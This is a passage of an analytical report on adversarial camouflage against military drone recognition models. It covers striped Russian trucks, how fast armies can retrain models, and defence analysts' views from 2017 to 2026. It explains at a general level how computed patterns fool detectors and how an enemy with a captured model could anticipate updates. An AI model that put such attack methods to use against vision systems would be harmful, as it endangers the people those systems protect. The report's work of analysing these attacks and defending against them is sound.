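The published accounts do not mention a surrogate model, captured Hornet software or a program that could have designed the stripes. White paint over standard green looks more like a crew's own brushwork than a computed pattern. But appearance is poor evidence, because Apruzzese and colleagues could not tell a computed attack from an educated guess by looking at phishing pages, and a careful designer might choose shapes that soldiers can paint by hand.

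On the available evidence, the striped trucks are best described as improvised out-of-distribution inputs. Whoever painted them probably wanted to make a model err, so they also fit a broad definition of an adversarial attack. Researchers usually mean something narrower, a pattern that someone has optimised against a model. Let $D(T)$ be the chance that a particular model detects a truck painted with pattern $T$. A crew that invents a pattern can expect the average result for patterns of that sort, while an attacker with a computer looks for the best one:

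$$\text{improvised: } \mathbb{E}_T[D(T)] \qquad\qquad \text{computed: } \min_T D(T)$$

In the Fraunhofer tests described earlier, the detector did much worse on computed blotches than on random blotches in the same colours.

An army can also close some of the gap without computing anything, by trying several patterns and keeping the best. If detection rates for hand-painted patterns are spread evenly between 30% and 70%, a single pattern will average 50%, and the best of ten will average about 34%. But the army would have to find out which pattern was best, and judging by the earlier calculation of how many attacks it must observe, this would probably be slow and costly. Swirls may have appeared after stripes because of such a search, or because a different crew preferred them.

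The distinction matters to researchers because most of them are testing a different theory from the one a successful striped truck would support. The truck's success would show that a fielded model fails on unfamiliar objects, which failures caused by rain and debris have already shown. It would not show whether an enemy can obtain a model's parameters, compute a pattern on a surrogate model or print that pattern so that it still works.

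Whether a pattern was improvised or computed also affects what a developer should do. A developer can respond to improvised paint by adding more varied vehicles to the training set and having the software flag unfamiliar objects to an operator. If the pattern was computed, the developer also has to ask how the enemy learned about the model, and should expect the next pattern to exploit the retrained version. Improvised paint requires no knowledge of the model, so it could weaken many different drones a little, whereas a computed pattern might cripple one model and transfer poorly to the rest.

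A truck driver has much less reason to care how somebody chose the pattern, because if the drone flies past, the driver survives either way. The difference would matter to the driver mainly for upkeep. A crew can touch up improvised stripes by eye because their exact position does not matter, but a computed pattern might stop working if the crew copied it carelessly or mud covered part of it.

### Why combat use is hard to confirm

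Each side has only some of the necessary records. Ukraine may have video and software logs from its drones, but trucks that both the software and the operator missed will not be listed as detections unless someone rewatches the footage. Russia knows which trucks came back, but usually not whether a drone flew over them and failed to recognise them. Neither side publishes these records. When RFE/RL asked about the paint, Brave1's spokesperson said that Ukraine was continuously adapting to new camouflage and declined to give specifics. That reply could reflect a serious problem, a minor one or routine updates.

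Public counts of losses also lack a comparison group. Oko Gora's figure, as Charter 97 reports it, doesn't separate painted trucks from plain ones, and it covers weeks when few if any trucks had stripes. Even a count that did separate them would be hard to interpret without knowing how many of each were on the road. If $b$ is the striped share of burnt trucks and $r$ is the striped share of traffic, a striped truck's risk of burning relative to a plain truck's is

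$$\frac{b/(1-b)}{r/(1-r)}$$

If three of 60 burnt trucks had stripes and 10% of all trucks did, striped trucks would have burnt about half as often as plain ones, but if only 2% of all trucks had stripes, the striped ones would have burnt about 2.6 times as often. A count of three is also compatible with a long-run average from about 0.6 to 8.8, so chance alone could make harmful stripes look beneficial.

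Russia was making other changes at the same time. Charter 97 reports that cargo traffic on the main road to Crimea had been restricted since 21 May, nine days before the Defense Express report. If losses on that road fell in June, the lighter traffic could explain it. Nets, jamming, smoke and new routes could also affect losses. Commanders may also paint the trucks that drive the most dangerous roads first, which would make the paint look less effective than it is.

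Strike videos are no substitute for this information, because armies choose which ones to release. If Ukrainian drones made 100 attacks on striped trucks, an 80% hit rate would produce 80 clips of successful strikes and a 20% hit rate would produce 20, and either number is enough for a convincing compilation. A clip of a burning striped truck proves that the paint does not always work, but it rarely shows whether software or a person found the truck.

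Both armies also have reasons to mislead. A Ukrainian commander has reason to call the paint useless if it works, so that Russia abandons it, and would probably say the same if it doesn't, to reassure his own side. Kolesnyk's statement is therefore weak evidence either way. Russia might exaggerate the effect to encourage its drivers or play it down so that Ukraine does not bother to retrain. The Russian bloggers' doubts are a little more persuasive because they could make Russia look incompetent, but the bloggers had no access to the Hornet's software.

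Some claims also grew stronger as others repeated them. RFE/RL wrote that zebra patterns "may be able" to mislead some optical systems. The Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), which summarizes the RFE/RL article, says "experts confirm" that the patterns can do so. The Russian site InoSMI ran a translated article from the American magazine The National Interest under a headline saying that Ukrainian drones now see worse, though the page's other title says only that Russia has taken inspiration from First World War camouflage.

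Maurin describes a deception whose effect was much easier to observe. In January 2025, Ukrainian troops did not know who held a trench near Pokrovsk, and believed that Russian forces were listening to their radio. Maurin pretended to be in the trench and called for help. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two figures leaving a bunker to search the trench, along with an unarmed third person. When a truck's paint fools a drone, there is no such reaction to observe, because the drone does nothing unusual.

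### Evidence that would confirm a case

Confirming an adversarial attack in the research sense would require proof of how someone made the pattern and proof that it worked. The two would come from different records.

| Evidence | What it would establish |
|---|---|
| Design files, or an order that names the model under attack | That somebody computed the pattern, and against which model |
| The same complex pattern, accurately reproduced on many trucks | That crews followed a common design, though not necessarily a computed one |
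| Complete drone footage and detection logs for striped and plain trucks in similar conditions | How often the software missed each kind of truck |
| Tests of the drone's actual software on the real pattern and on random stripes | Whether the arrangement matters or any strange paint would do |
| Loss records for trucks that an army chose at random for painting, with the number of trips each made | Whether the paint saves trucks once human operators and other defences have played their part |

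Outsiders could attempt a version of the fourth test with photographs and public detectors. They would reproduce the pattern on a computer model of the truck, make 99 random patterns with similar colours and stripe widths, and compare how well each hides the truck. A pattern that nobody had optimised would have only a 1% chance of beating all 99. Repeating the test on many detectors would require more random patterns to guard against lucky results. A negative result would not rule out a computed attack, because the designer might have used a detection model that outsiders do not have.

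## Evidence on how fast models are retrained and how long an attack lasts

A pattern that fools an enemy's recognition model stops working once the enemy retrains the model on it and installs the new version. There is little public evidence on how long this takes. The most useful figures are RAND's rough estimates and the US Navy's results with underwater drones, but neither measures a response to patterns painted on vehicles.

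### Five stages and an example

An army whose drones start missing painted trucks has to notice the misses, collect and label pictures of the trucks, retrain the model, test the new version and deliver it to the drones. If it does these one after another, the pattern's useful life is

$$L = t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{collect}} + t_{\text{retrain}} + t_{\text{test}} + t_{\text{deliver}}$$

The figures below are invented, to show how the stages add up for a well-organised army and a badly organised one.

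| Stage | Fast army | Slow army |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the misses | 4 days | 20 days |
| Collect and label pictures | 4 days | 20 days |
| Retrain the model | 1 day | 5 days |
| Test the new version | 2 days | 15 days |
| Deliver it to the drones | 3 days | 30 days |
| Total | 14 days | 90 days |

Retraining is the shortest stage for both armies, so faster computers would hardly help either of them.

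Suppose the other side has 200 trucks and can paint 20 a day, so painting them all takes ten days. If each truck goes back on the road as soon as it is dry, the opposing army can start retraining when the first one appears. The average truck returns about five days after that, so it gets 9 days of protection against an army that retrains in 14 days and 85 against one that takes 90. If the trucks stay hidden until the last one is ready, each gets the full 14 or 90 days.

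In a RAND report, Zhang and colleagues give rough times for similar stages: days to weeks to develop a fix, hours to deliver software, and weeks to train personnel. They call the time to notice an attack "highly variable". These estimates apply lessons from electronic warfare in the Second World War, when the side that recognised and replaced a defeated device fastest gained an advantage. They are not measurements of an actual update.

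### Noticing the misses

According to Zhang and colleagues, how long it takes to notice an attack depends on luck, how often people spot-check the software, and statistical alerts. The effect of spot checks is easy to estimate. If drones film $n$ painted trucks a day, the software misses all of them, and reviewers rewatch a random share $s$ of the footage, a reviewer will see one after $1/(sn)$ days on average. With 1% of footage reviewed, that is 4 days if the drones film 25 painted trucks a day and 20 days if they film 5, as in the table.

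This assumes that one truck is enough to reveal the pattern. Bright stripes would probably be noticed that quickly, and journalists were writing about Russia's striped trucks almost as soon as they appeared. An army can start retraining on photographs of such trucks before it knows whether the paint works. A pattern in ordinary camouflage colours could keep working for much longer, because each miss would look like one of the many the software makes anyway.

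### Collecting and labelling pictures

Todd Humphreys, the specialist who thought the striped paint might work, told RFE/RL that a classifier would need retraining on "thousands of images" of painted vehicles. The other side could then change the paint and start the cycle again.

A drone's video contains thousands of frames, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If each sighting of a truck gives 20 usefully different pictures, a set of 2,000 takes 100 sightings. An army that films 25 painted trucks a day would collect them in 4 days, and one that films five a day would take 20. An army that keeps its old footage can search it for trucks that the software missed, and may already have most of the pictures it needs.

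Ukraine is well placed to retrain its models quickly. Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* (2026) reports that more than 9,000 Ukrainian drones are in the air collecting footage, and that Ukraine is probably ahead of Russia in organising its data into searchable databases. Analysts quoted in the article describe Russia's systems as a patchwork that mostly serves senior commanders. An adversarial pattern on Ukrainian trucks might therefore fool Russian models for longer than an equally good one on Russian trucks would fool Ukrainian models.

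Raw footage has to be labelled and cleaned before a model can be trained on it. A developer for Ukraine's National Guard, who goes by "Walrus", told Euromaidan Press that this work is, along with training, the slowest and most expensive part of building a good model. But labelling pictures of a single new pattern takes less work than labelling a whole data set. At a minute per picture, 2,000 pictures take about 33 hours to label, which a small team could finish in a day or two.

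The drones that most need a retrained model may also supply the fewest examples for training it. When jamming cuts a drone's link and it switches to its own vision, it can't send back video of a truck it missed, and it doesn't return. Its army has to rely on video from other drones that filmed the same road.

Other armed forces discard much of what their sensors record. In *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*, Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026) quote a US Navy technology chief as saying the Navy captures "minuscule percentages" of the roughly 150 terabytes its warships' sensors produce each day.

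In March 2026 Ukraine began offering allies the use of its battlefield data. Partners can train models on the footage but can't take it away. Steckler and Winter-Levy think this gives partners a reason to keep cooperating, since old footage loses value as the fighting changes. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* that Ukraine opened the system to as many as 12 British defence companies in September. Hale (2026) reports in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* that the company Enabled Intelligence plans to train drone models on 500,000 hours of footage from the war. More developers with fresher data should be able to respond faster, but there seems to be no public figure for how long Ukraine takes to update a drone after a new Russian paint scheme appears.

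### Making pictures instead of waiting for them

A developer who lacks photographs of a new camouflage can try to generate them. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, tested this in September 2026 at the Dutch defence research organisation TNO and Radboud University. They started with 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles, 24 for each of 15 types. They used image-editing models, which follow written instructions, to add branches, netting or multi-spectral camouflage, a covering that also hides a vehicle from sensors such as thermal cameras.

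They trained a detector on a mixture of original and edited pictures and tested it on 303 real photographs of camouflaged vehicles. As a control, they trained another version on pictures with plain black bars across them, which hide parts of the vehicle without looking like camouflage. The table shows mean average precision, the measure used in RAND's radar test, averaged over three training runs. "Qwen" is the better of the two editing models, and the percentages are the share of edited pictures in the mixture.

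| Training pictures | No camouflage | All camouflage | Branches | Netting | Multi-spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| With black bars (25%) | 87.5 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| With Qwen edits (25%) | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| With edits by fine-tuned Qwen (25%) | 86.1 | 67.5 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 |
| With edits by fine-tuned Qwen (50%) | 85.6 | 64.9 | 62.9 | 72.3 | 79.8 |

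Camouflage lowered the original detector's score by about 30 points, and the Qwen edits recovered 13 of them without any photographs of camouflaged vehicles. The quality of the edits mattered, since pictures from the other editing model, Flux, raised the overall score only to 61.4, slightly less than the black bars did.

Qwen did badly at multi-spectral camouflage, probably because it had seen few examples, so Stein and colleagues fine-tuned it on 14 pairs of pictures. Each pair had a real photograph of a vehicle with the camouflage and a copy from which Qwen had removed it. This is the most useful result for responding quickly to new paint, because an army might find 14 good photographs within days of the first sighting, long before it had thousands.

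The test was easier than a drone's task in one respect, because most of the photographs were close-ups taken from the ground. The vehicle was plainly visible, so the difficulty was telling similar types apart. The study used one detector and ordinary camouflage. A computed pattern may be harder to imitate, since its effect can depend on details that an editing model redraws wrongly, but a developer with a clear photograph of the pattern could paste it onto pictures of trucks.

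The netting result is also a problem for sceptics who recommend nets over computed patterns. Nets still hide a vehicle from people, but they lose some of their effect on software once a developer has trained it to handle them, as radar reflectors did in RAND's test.

### Delivering the update

The best-documented case of faster updates is the US Navy's Project AMMO, which updates the recognition models on underwater drones so that they can find new types of mine. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces, helped start it in 2022. DIU's *Arize Ai*, a page about one of the contractors, lists the steps: monitoring the model in use, getting data off the drone, retraining the model, adapting it to the drone's hardware and validating it. The page gives enemy activity as one reason to do this quickly.

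The Navy tried the system at an exercise in autumn 2023. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that the time to update a model fell by 97%, from six months to a few days. *Mean time to effect* (2026), by the contractor Domino Data Lab, reports similar drops, from 12 months to 6 days for retraining and from 6 months to 6 days for deployment. Much of the old delay arose because the Navy had tied software updates to hardware maintenance, so a better model had to wait until the vehicle was due for service.

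In April 2026 the Navy awarded Domino a further contract worth up to $99.7 million. *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (Stone, 2026) quotes the company's chief operating officer as saying that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz "in a week rather than a year". The example was hypothetical and came from the company selling the product, and the Navy had no immediate comment. None of these figures measures how many more mines the updated models find.

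AMMO shows that an armed force can remove months of delay by reorganising how it delivers software. But the Navy's underwater drones return and can be updated between missions, which isn't possible with an attack drone that flies only once. A model that runs on a server, as Ukraine's Avengers does, is easier to update than one on a drone because a single update reaches every user. RAND's estimate of hours is most believable for server-based models.

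Attack drones already in storage are the hardest to update. If a unit holds a four-week supply, uses the oldest first and can't update them itself, a new model installed at the factory won't be used for four weeks, and a pattern that fools the old model will keep working until then. Updating stored drones by hand is possible, but 5,000 drones at ten minutes each would take more than 800 hours of work.

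### What retraining can spoil

Retraining a model on a new pattern changes the parameters it uses to recognise everything else, so it can get worse at old patterns. Researchers call this forgetting, and the usual remedy is to mix old pictures with the new. This worked fairly well for Stein and colleagues, whose detectors kept their accuracy on uncamouflaged vehicles, but there was a trade-off between types of camouflage. Raising the share of fine-tuned edits from 25% to 50% improved the multi-spectral score by 3 points and cut the score for branches by 6. A developer who tested the new version only on the latest pattern would miss such a loss, which is a reason not to shorten the testing stage.

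The new model may also raise more false alarms. A detector that has learned to associate bold stripes with army trucks might flag a road-maintenance lorry with hazard markings. Suppose that 20 striped army trucks and 2,000 civilian vehicles use a road each day, and that retraining has these effects:

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Army trucks detected | 35%, or 7 a day | 70%, or 14 a day |
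| Civilian vehicles flagged | 0.5%, or 10 a day | 1.5%, or 30 a day |
| Share of alerts that are army trucks | 41% | 32% |

The model finds twice as many army trucks, but each alert is less likely to be right. An operator can reject the extra false alarms, though this takes some time. A drone that picks its own targets might attack a striped civilian lorry. The developer can reduce this danger by adding pictures of striped civilian vehicles to the training set, but has to find them first.

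### One pattern or every pattern

Zhang and colleagues write that once an army has detected an attack, updating a model against "that specific example" is often trivial. The update requires only pictures of one paint scheme. Making a model robust to every pattern is harder, because it has to withstand the worst one anyone could paint. Mądry and colleagues posed the same kind of problem for small pixel changes, and even that version is still largely unsolved.

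The black bars suggest that training on one pattern can help a detector with some others, but not all. The bars don't resemble real camouflage, yet training on them improved the detector's scores on branches and netting, probably because it learned to recognise vehicles from whichever parts were visible. However, the multi-spectral score fell from 75.4 to 71.2. Training on each new paint scheme might likewise teach a model to rely less on colour and more on wheels and outline, in which case later patterns would be less likely to fool it than the first.

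However, an enemy with a captured copy of the model can prepare for the update. It can retrain the copy on its first pattern, as it expects the developer to do, and compute a second pattern to fool the retrained copy. The second pattern will not fit the real update exactly, because the developer will use different pictures, but it could be ready before the first one fails. The enemy would then need time mainly to notice the update and repaint.

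### Who gains from a fast cycle

The side that can finish its change first has the advantage. An army that updates its drones in 14 days is ahead of one that needs a month to repaint its trucks, but it loses much of that advantage if the other army has spare patterns and enough workshops. If the 200 trucks in the example get a new pattern every 14 days, and the enemy needs 14 days to update its drones for each one, the average truck is protected for 9 days in every 14. At the $300 per truck assumed in the earlier cost comparison, each round of repainting costs $60,000, not counting the new design or the time the trucks spend off the road.

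Two weeks of protection is poor value on a quiet front but could be worth having in an offensive, when the army needs its trucks most and drones attack them most often. Suppose 500 trucks supply a two-week offensive and face 300 drone attacks. Under the earlier assumptions about the hit rate and the pattern's effects, the army loses 129 trucks without the pattern and about 115 with it. Design and painting cost $650,000, or roughly $47,000 for each truck saved, compared with $134,000 in the three-month example. Nets would save more trucks where they were in place, but crews can't put them over roads the army hasn't captured yet.

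To get the full two weeks, the army would have to paint all 500 trucks before the enemy saw any of them. At 20 a day, that would take 25 days, longer than the pattern would last once revealed, so the army would need covered workshops and more painters. It also couldn't test the pattern against real enemy drones beforehand without revealing it. If the enemy updated its model for another reason in the meantime, the army would find out only after the offensive began.

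## Assessments by defence analysts since 2017

Defence analysts have warned about adversarial attacks since at least 2017, based mostly on other people's laboratory experiments. Their judgements became more conditional after about 2022. Some now argue that nobody can say how serious the danger is until armies test their own systems.

### Warnings from 2017 to 2021

In 2017, scientists advising the Pentagon illustrated adversarial attacks with a photograph of a panda, which a classifier had labelled correctly with 57.7% confidence. After tiny computed changes to the pixels, the classifier called it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. The scientists argued that a model with millions of inputs will always get some pockets of images wrong, and that errors a company could tolerate would probably be unacceptable in a military system. They suggested placing the network in a larger system whose other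 components supervise it. The evidence for their warning was an edited image file from a 2014 paper by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy.

Two years later, *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, called the danger "serious, widespread, and already here" and listed the military among the five areas most exposed. Its main example is a few pieces of tape that make a self-driving car mistake a stop sign for a green light. It argues that attackers have an inherent advantage because training data are finite while the variations an attacker can create are infinite. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a crew that can paint a truck in endless ways still has to find a design that works on a moving drone's camera, and the number of possible designs doesn't show how hard that is.

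In *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning*, RAND researchers Waltzman and Szayna (2019) imagined a future battle in which an enemy tricks an American targeting system into reading grenade flashes as cannon fire. American tanks then fire on their own side, killing six soldiers. The story is based on a real event, but the tanks in that event had no computer vision, so the event shows that people can make this kind of mistake. Their technical evidence is an experiment in which a vision model mistook a rotated revolver for a mousetrap. They worry mainly about decision-support software, which analyses large amounts of data and advises commanders.

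The warnings published in 2020 relied partly on events that involved no attacker. The research organisation CNA called vulnerability to adversarial attacks a major unsolved problem, but its real-world example of AI's brittleness was a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla's software failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky. In *How Adversarial Attacks Could Destabilize Military AI Systems*, which the think tank CNAS promoted in February 2020, Danks compared military AI to the automated trading programs whose interactions have caused sudden stock market crashes. The comparison raises a good question about what happens when many systems react to one another, but it is not evidence that an enemy could trigger such a reaction with a painted pattern.

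In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised the US government, made the strongest claim about the threat. Its *Emerging Threats in the AI Era* states that "the threat is not hypothetical", because attacks were already affecting commercial machine-learning systems. It also cites a survey in which only three of 28 organisations had the right tools to secure their models. Its source for documented attacks is a collection of case studies that MITRE later developed into ATLAS. Among the cases that Raff and colleagues reviewed, only one, a tax fraud, clearly involved criminals attacking a working model for money.

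The commission's sentence was about commercial systems, but others soon repeated it in discussions of war. Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted it in an article about Lieutenant General Mary O'Brien, then the Air Force's intelligence and cyber chief, who said that if an enemy could inject uncertainty into AI-assisted decisions, the force would be "kind of dead in the water". O'Brien was asking about how to protect algorithms and training data, which is largely a different problem from camouflage. The Cipher Brief's *Counter AI May Be the Most Important AI Battlefront* also calls threats "no longer hypothetical", after describing how researchers extracted private pictures from models and got language models to produce dangerous text.

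### Proposals to attack enemy models

Others saw the same weakness as an opportunity. Nick Wager of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency told a conference that autonomy may look like a critical vulnerability, but one that both sides share. He added, "We are good at this" (Breaking Defense, 2019).

In the Marine Corps master's thesis *Negative, suppression is VOID*, Strom (2021) gives a tactical reason to invest in adversarial attacks. Marines normally fire at an enemy to keep him under cover while they move, but an autonomous weapon feels no fear and won't take cover. Strom therefore wants ways to deceive it, and compares altering the model's inputs with corrupting its training data. The tests used simple classifiers that separate clusters of simulated points, a much easier task than interpreting images from a weapon's camera.

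A 2022 article from the U.S. Naval Institute urges the Navy to start painting ships to mislead recognition software. If a model has learned that destroyers have grey hulls while container ships are black, blue or green, repainting a destroyer could disguise it. The paint would have to cover the decks as well, because satellites and drones view ships from above. The article acknowledges that the Navy would have no access to the enemy's model or its outputs, and would have to test designs on its best guess at that model. It also notes the lack of comparable public research on fooling radar classifiers. The article bases its claim that a few patches of paint might be enough on experiments with tape on road signs.

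These proposals face the same practical obstacles as an enemy attack on American systems. An analyst who thinks printed patterns are too fragile to threaten American drones should also doubt that they would hide American ships, unless the enemy's models are weaker or easier to obtain.

### More conditional judgements

By the end of 2022, RAND's experiments had suggested that attacks designed to hide objects were less of a risk than academic papers implied. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter in a study of how the US Air Force should test AI, tries to separate practical attacks from academic ones. It finds that attacks requiring unimpeded access to a model are "unlikely to be practical" against Air Force systems with ordinary security. The committee expects most attackers to break into the surrounding software and networks instead.

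Later in the chapter, the committee qualifies this finding. Attackers might develop an attack on a more accessible model and rely on it transferring to the target, or change the scene in front of a sensor without breaking into any system. The committee wants the Air Force to study an enemy who can use only camouflage and concealment. It also suggests considering "battle reserve" models, presumably ones kept back so that the enemy can't prepare for them.

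The finding applies better to guarded servers than to drones, which an enemy can capture. The committee also writes that authenticating every part of a deployed system, including its sensors, would largely deal with attacks on it. Authentication can prove that a picture came from the right camera, but not whether the truck in it has been painted to mislead.

The committee ran no attacks of its own. It calls the standard image collections inadequate for simulating operational attacks and says that researchers do not yet understand how attacks affect people working with AI.

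Hinton (2023), a British artillery officer, is more sceptical. *Adversarial AI: Coming of age or overhyped?*, published in September 2023 by the Alan Turing Institute's security centre, calls the move from laboratory to battlefield "very difficult". Hinton bases much of the case on two results, saying that an experiment found software could still identify a moving vehicle every 3.3 seconds despite adversarial camouflage, and that an effective patch would have to be the size of a football field.

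Both figures match those of Zhang and colleagues at RAND. They are weaker evidence than Hinton implies, because the first was calculated rather than measured and the second is an estimate for an aircraft 250 km away. Hinton's article therefore adds almost no independent support to RAND's conclusion. However, Hinton writes that such attacks could be a significant vulnerability in future systems.

Kuntz (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence And War*, a report for the think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon has no general way to predict how accurate or robust its AI will be in combat. Some programmes have excellent measurements of their own, but commanders can't use these to predict how a larger system would perform. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* similarly finds that proper benchmarking studies for national security are rare.

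Kuntz is most concerned about a future network that would find hundreds or thousands of enemy targets across a whole theatre of war and assign weapons to them, perhaps without waiting for a human. Suppose such a network faces 500 tanks and detects 90% of them on average. If it misses tanks independently, about 50 will get through, and almost never more than 75. But if the enemy paints every tank the same way, and the paint has a 10% chance of completely fooling the network's only model, either all 500 tanks will get through or none will. Average accuracy is the same in both cases, so a commander would also need to know how the errors are related.

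### DARPA's attempt to test fielded systems

In March 2025 DARPA announced the SABER testing programme to collect some of the missing evidence. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they control the data and can see inside the model. SABER's red team, a group that plays the enemy, will instead attack autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft in a series of realistic exercises. The military could deploy these systems within one to three years.

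Even a successful SABER attack might not settle the dispute over printed patterns. DARPA's *SABER Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) confirms that tampering with a model's software environment also counts as a valid attack. If the red team stops a vehicle that way, it will show that the vehicle is insecure but not that camouflage can fool its camera. To help settle the dispute, the results would need to list each type of attack separately, along with what the team knew about the model and how well plain paint or a net worked in the same exercise.

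AFCEA's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* reports that teams are developing the tools. DARPA appears to have published no results by early December 2026. Full proposals were due in May 2025 and the programme is meant to last 24 months, so it is unlikely to finish before mid-2027. The Pentagon may also keep the most useful findings secret, since an enemy could use them to learn which attacks work.

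### Chinese plans to deceive AI

China's military treats an enemy's AI as a target to attack. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*, published in November 2025, describes a doctrine of "counter-AI warfare" aimed at three things:

- **Data.** Troops change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, or feed false information into the enemy's systems. A coating or transmitter might make one vehicle resemble another, even down to its engine vibration.
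- **Algorithms.** Specialists craft inputs that exploit a model's weak points. A 2024 study by Chinese military researchers lists adversarial attacks among the available methods.
- **Computing power.** Forces strike data centres and communication links, or produce so much electromagnetic noise that the enemy's computers waste time on it.

In one night exercise in the Gobi Desert, the Red side set out decoy guns and false signatures of troops and units. The Blue side's sensors and AI-assisted targeting identified these as real. Blue's artillery fired on them and revealed its positions, and Red destroyed more than half of Blue's firing units. Defense One's account comes from the Red commander. It does not separate the AI's errors from those of the people using it, and the same decoys might also have fooled human observers.

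The products on sale are also mostly conventional. Huaqin Technology sells camouflage that hides vehicles from radar, infrared and visible-light sensors. Yangzhou Spark offers nets, coatings, smoke generators and radar reflectors, and JX Gauss makes inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts. The product closest to a computed attack is RealAI's RealSafe, which automatically generates test cases to fool a model. RealAI markets it as a defensive tool, but a similar program could help someone design an attack.

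China's writing therefore supports both sides of the wider dispute. It shows that a major military wants to make enemy AI fail and has included adversarial attacks in its plans. But the methods China is known to practise are mostly decoys and false signatures, as sceptics would expect.

### Comparing the questions

The table compares the main assessments by the attacker's goal, the systems considered, and the evidence used.

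| Assessment | Hiding or false targets | Present or future systems | Surveillance or weapons | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfer Center, 2019 | Both | Present | Both | Laboratory and road-sign demonstrations |
| Waltzman and Szayna, 2019 | False targets | Future | Weapons and decision support | An imagined battle and a laboratory experiment |
| NSCAI, 2021 | Not specified | Present commercial systems | Not specified | Case studies and a survey |
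| Zhang and colleagues, 2022 | Hiding | Near future | Surveillance | Their own experiments |
| National Academies, 2023 | Mostly unspecified | Present and future | Both | Published research and security practice |
| Hinton, 2023 | Mostly hiding | Both | Mostly surveillance | Published tests, especially RAND's |
| Kuntz, 2025 | Not specified | Future | A network combining both | Gaps in the Pentagon's measurements |
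| Chinese military writing, 2023–2025 | Both, with many decoys | Both | Both | Doctrine and exercises |

Some of these assessments seem to contradict each other but address different questions. RAND researchers' warning in 2019 was about tricking a system into shooting at the wrong target, while their reassurance in 2022 was about hiding from a system. A patch's failure to hide a Jeep is weak evidence about whether a targeting system could misclassify grenade flashes as cannon fire. NSCAI and the 2022 study are also compatible, because attacks on commercial software can be real while attacks on military cameras remain impractical.

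How much the threat from adversarial attacks grows will depend largely on how much imagery people still examine. SCSP's *Sensing the Threat*, a think tank report from August 2026, says that American intelligence and defence organisations still rely mainly on people to analyse imagery. For now, a pattern that fools only the software may therefore fail if an analyst has time to examine the image. When a drone has lost its radio link, only software examines its images. The report also says that no workforce can keep up with the volume of new imagery, so the share that only software examines will probably grow.

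Surveillance systems and weapons also tend to fail in different ways. The National Academies point out that a targeting system may need high precision, so that nearly everything it reports is a real target, while a surveillance system may need high recall, so that it misses little. If a weapon acts on detections above 50% confidence and a surveillance system reports anything above 25%, a patch that lowers a truck's score from 90% to 31% hides it from the weapon but not from the surveillance system. A crude decoy that scores 40% would waste an analyst's time but not draw the weapon's fire. A defence analyst who studied patches against weapons and one who studied decoys against surveillance could each find a serious problem, yet find the other's attack ineffective against the system they studied.

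The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for realistic testing that includes what an enemy might do. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive does not cover software that analyses intelligence and recommends targets. A pattern that hides a launcher from such software could keep it off the target list, so no weapon would be sent to attack it.

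Analysts also disagree when they address the same question, such as whether defenders can correct a model's errors fast enough. The Belfer Center describes the weakness as inherent in current methods and impossible to fix for now. The US Army War College's *From Reliability to Fit* is more optimistic about systems that identify objects, because people can in principle check an identification and retrain the model if it is wrong. Like other human checks, this works better for false targets than for hidden ones.

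Analysts disagree most sharply over whether paint is worth trying. The U.S. Naval Institute article recommends that the Navy begin disguising ships from algorithms without knowing the enemy's model, while Zhang and colleagues expect attackers to need a great deal of knowledge and to find cheaper methods more effective. The Navy could test this at modest cost by filming one ship in its usual grey, in a plain commercial colour and in a computed pattern, then running the footage through detectors that the pattern's designers had never seen. If the plain colour worked as well as the computed pattern, the Navy could use it instead.
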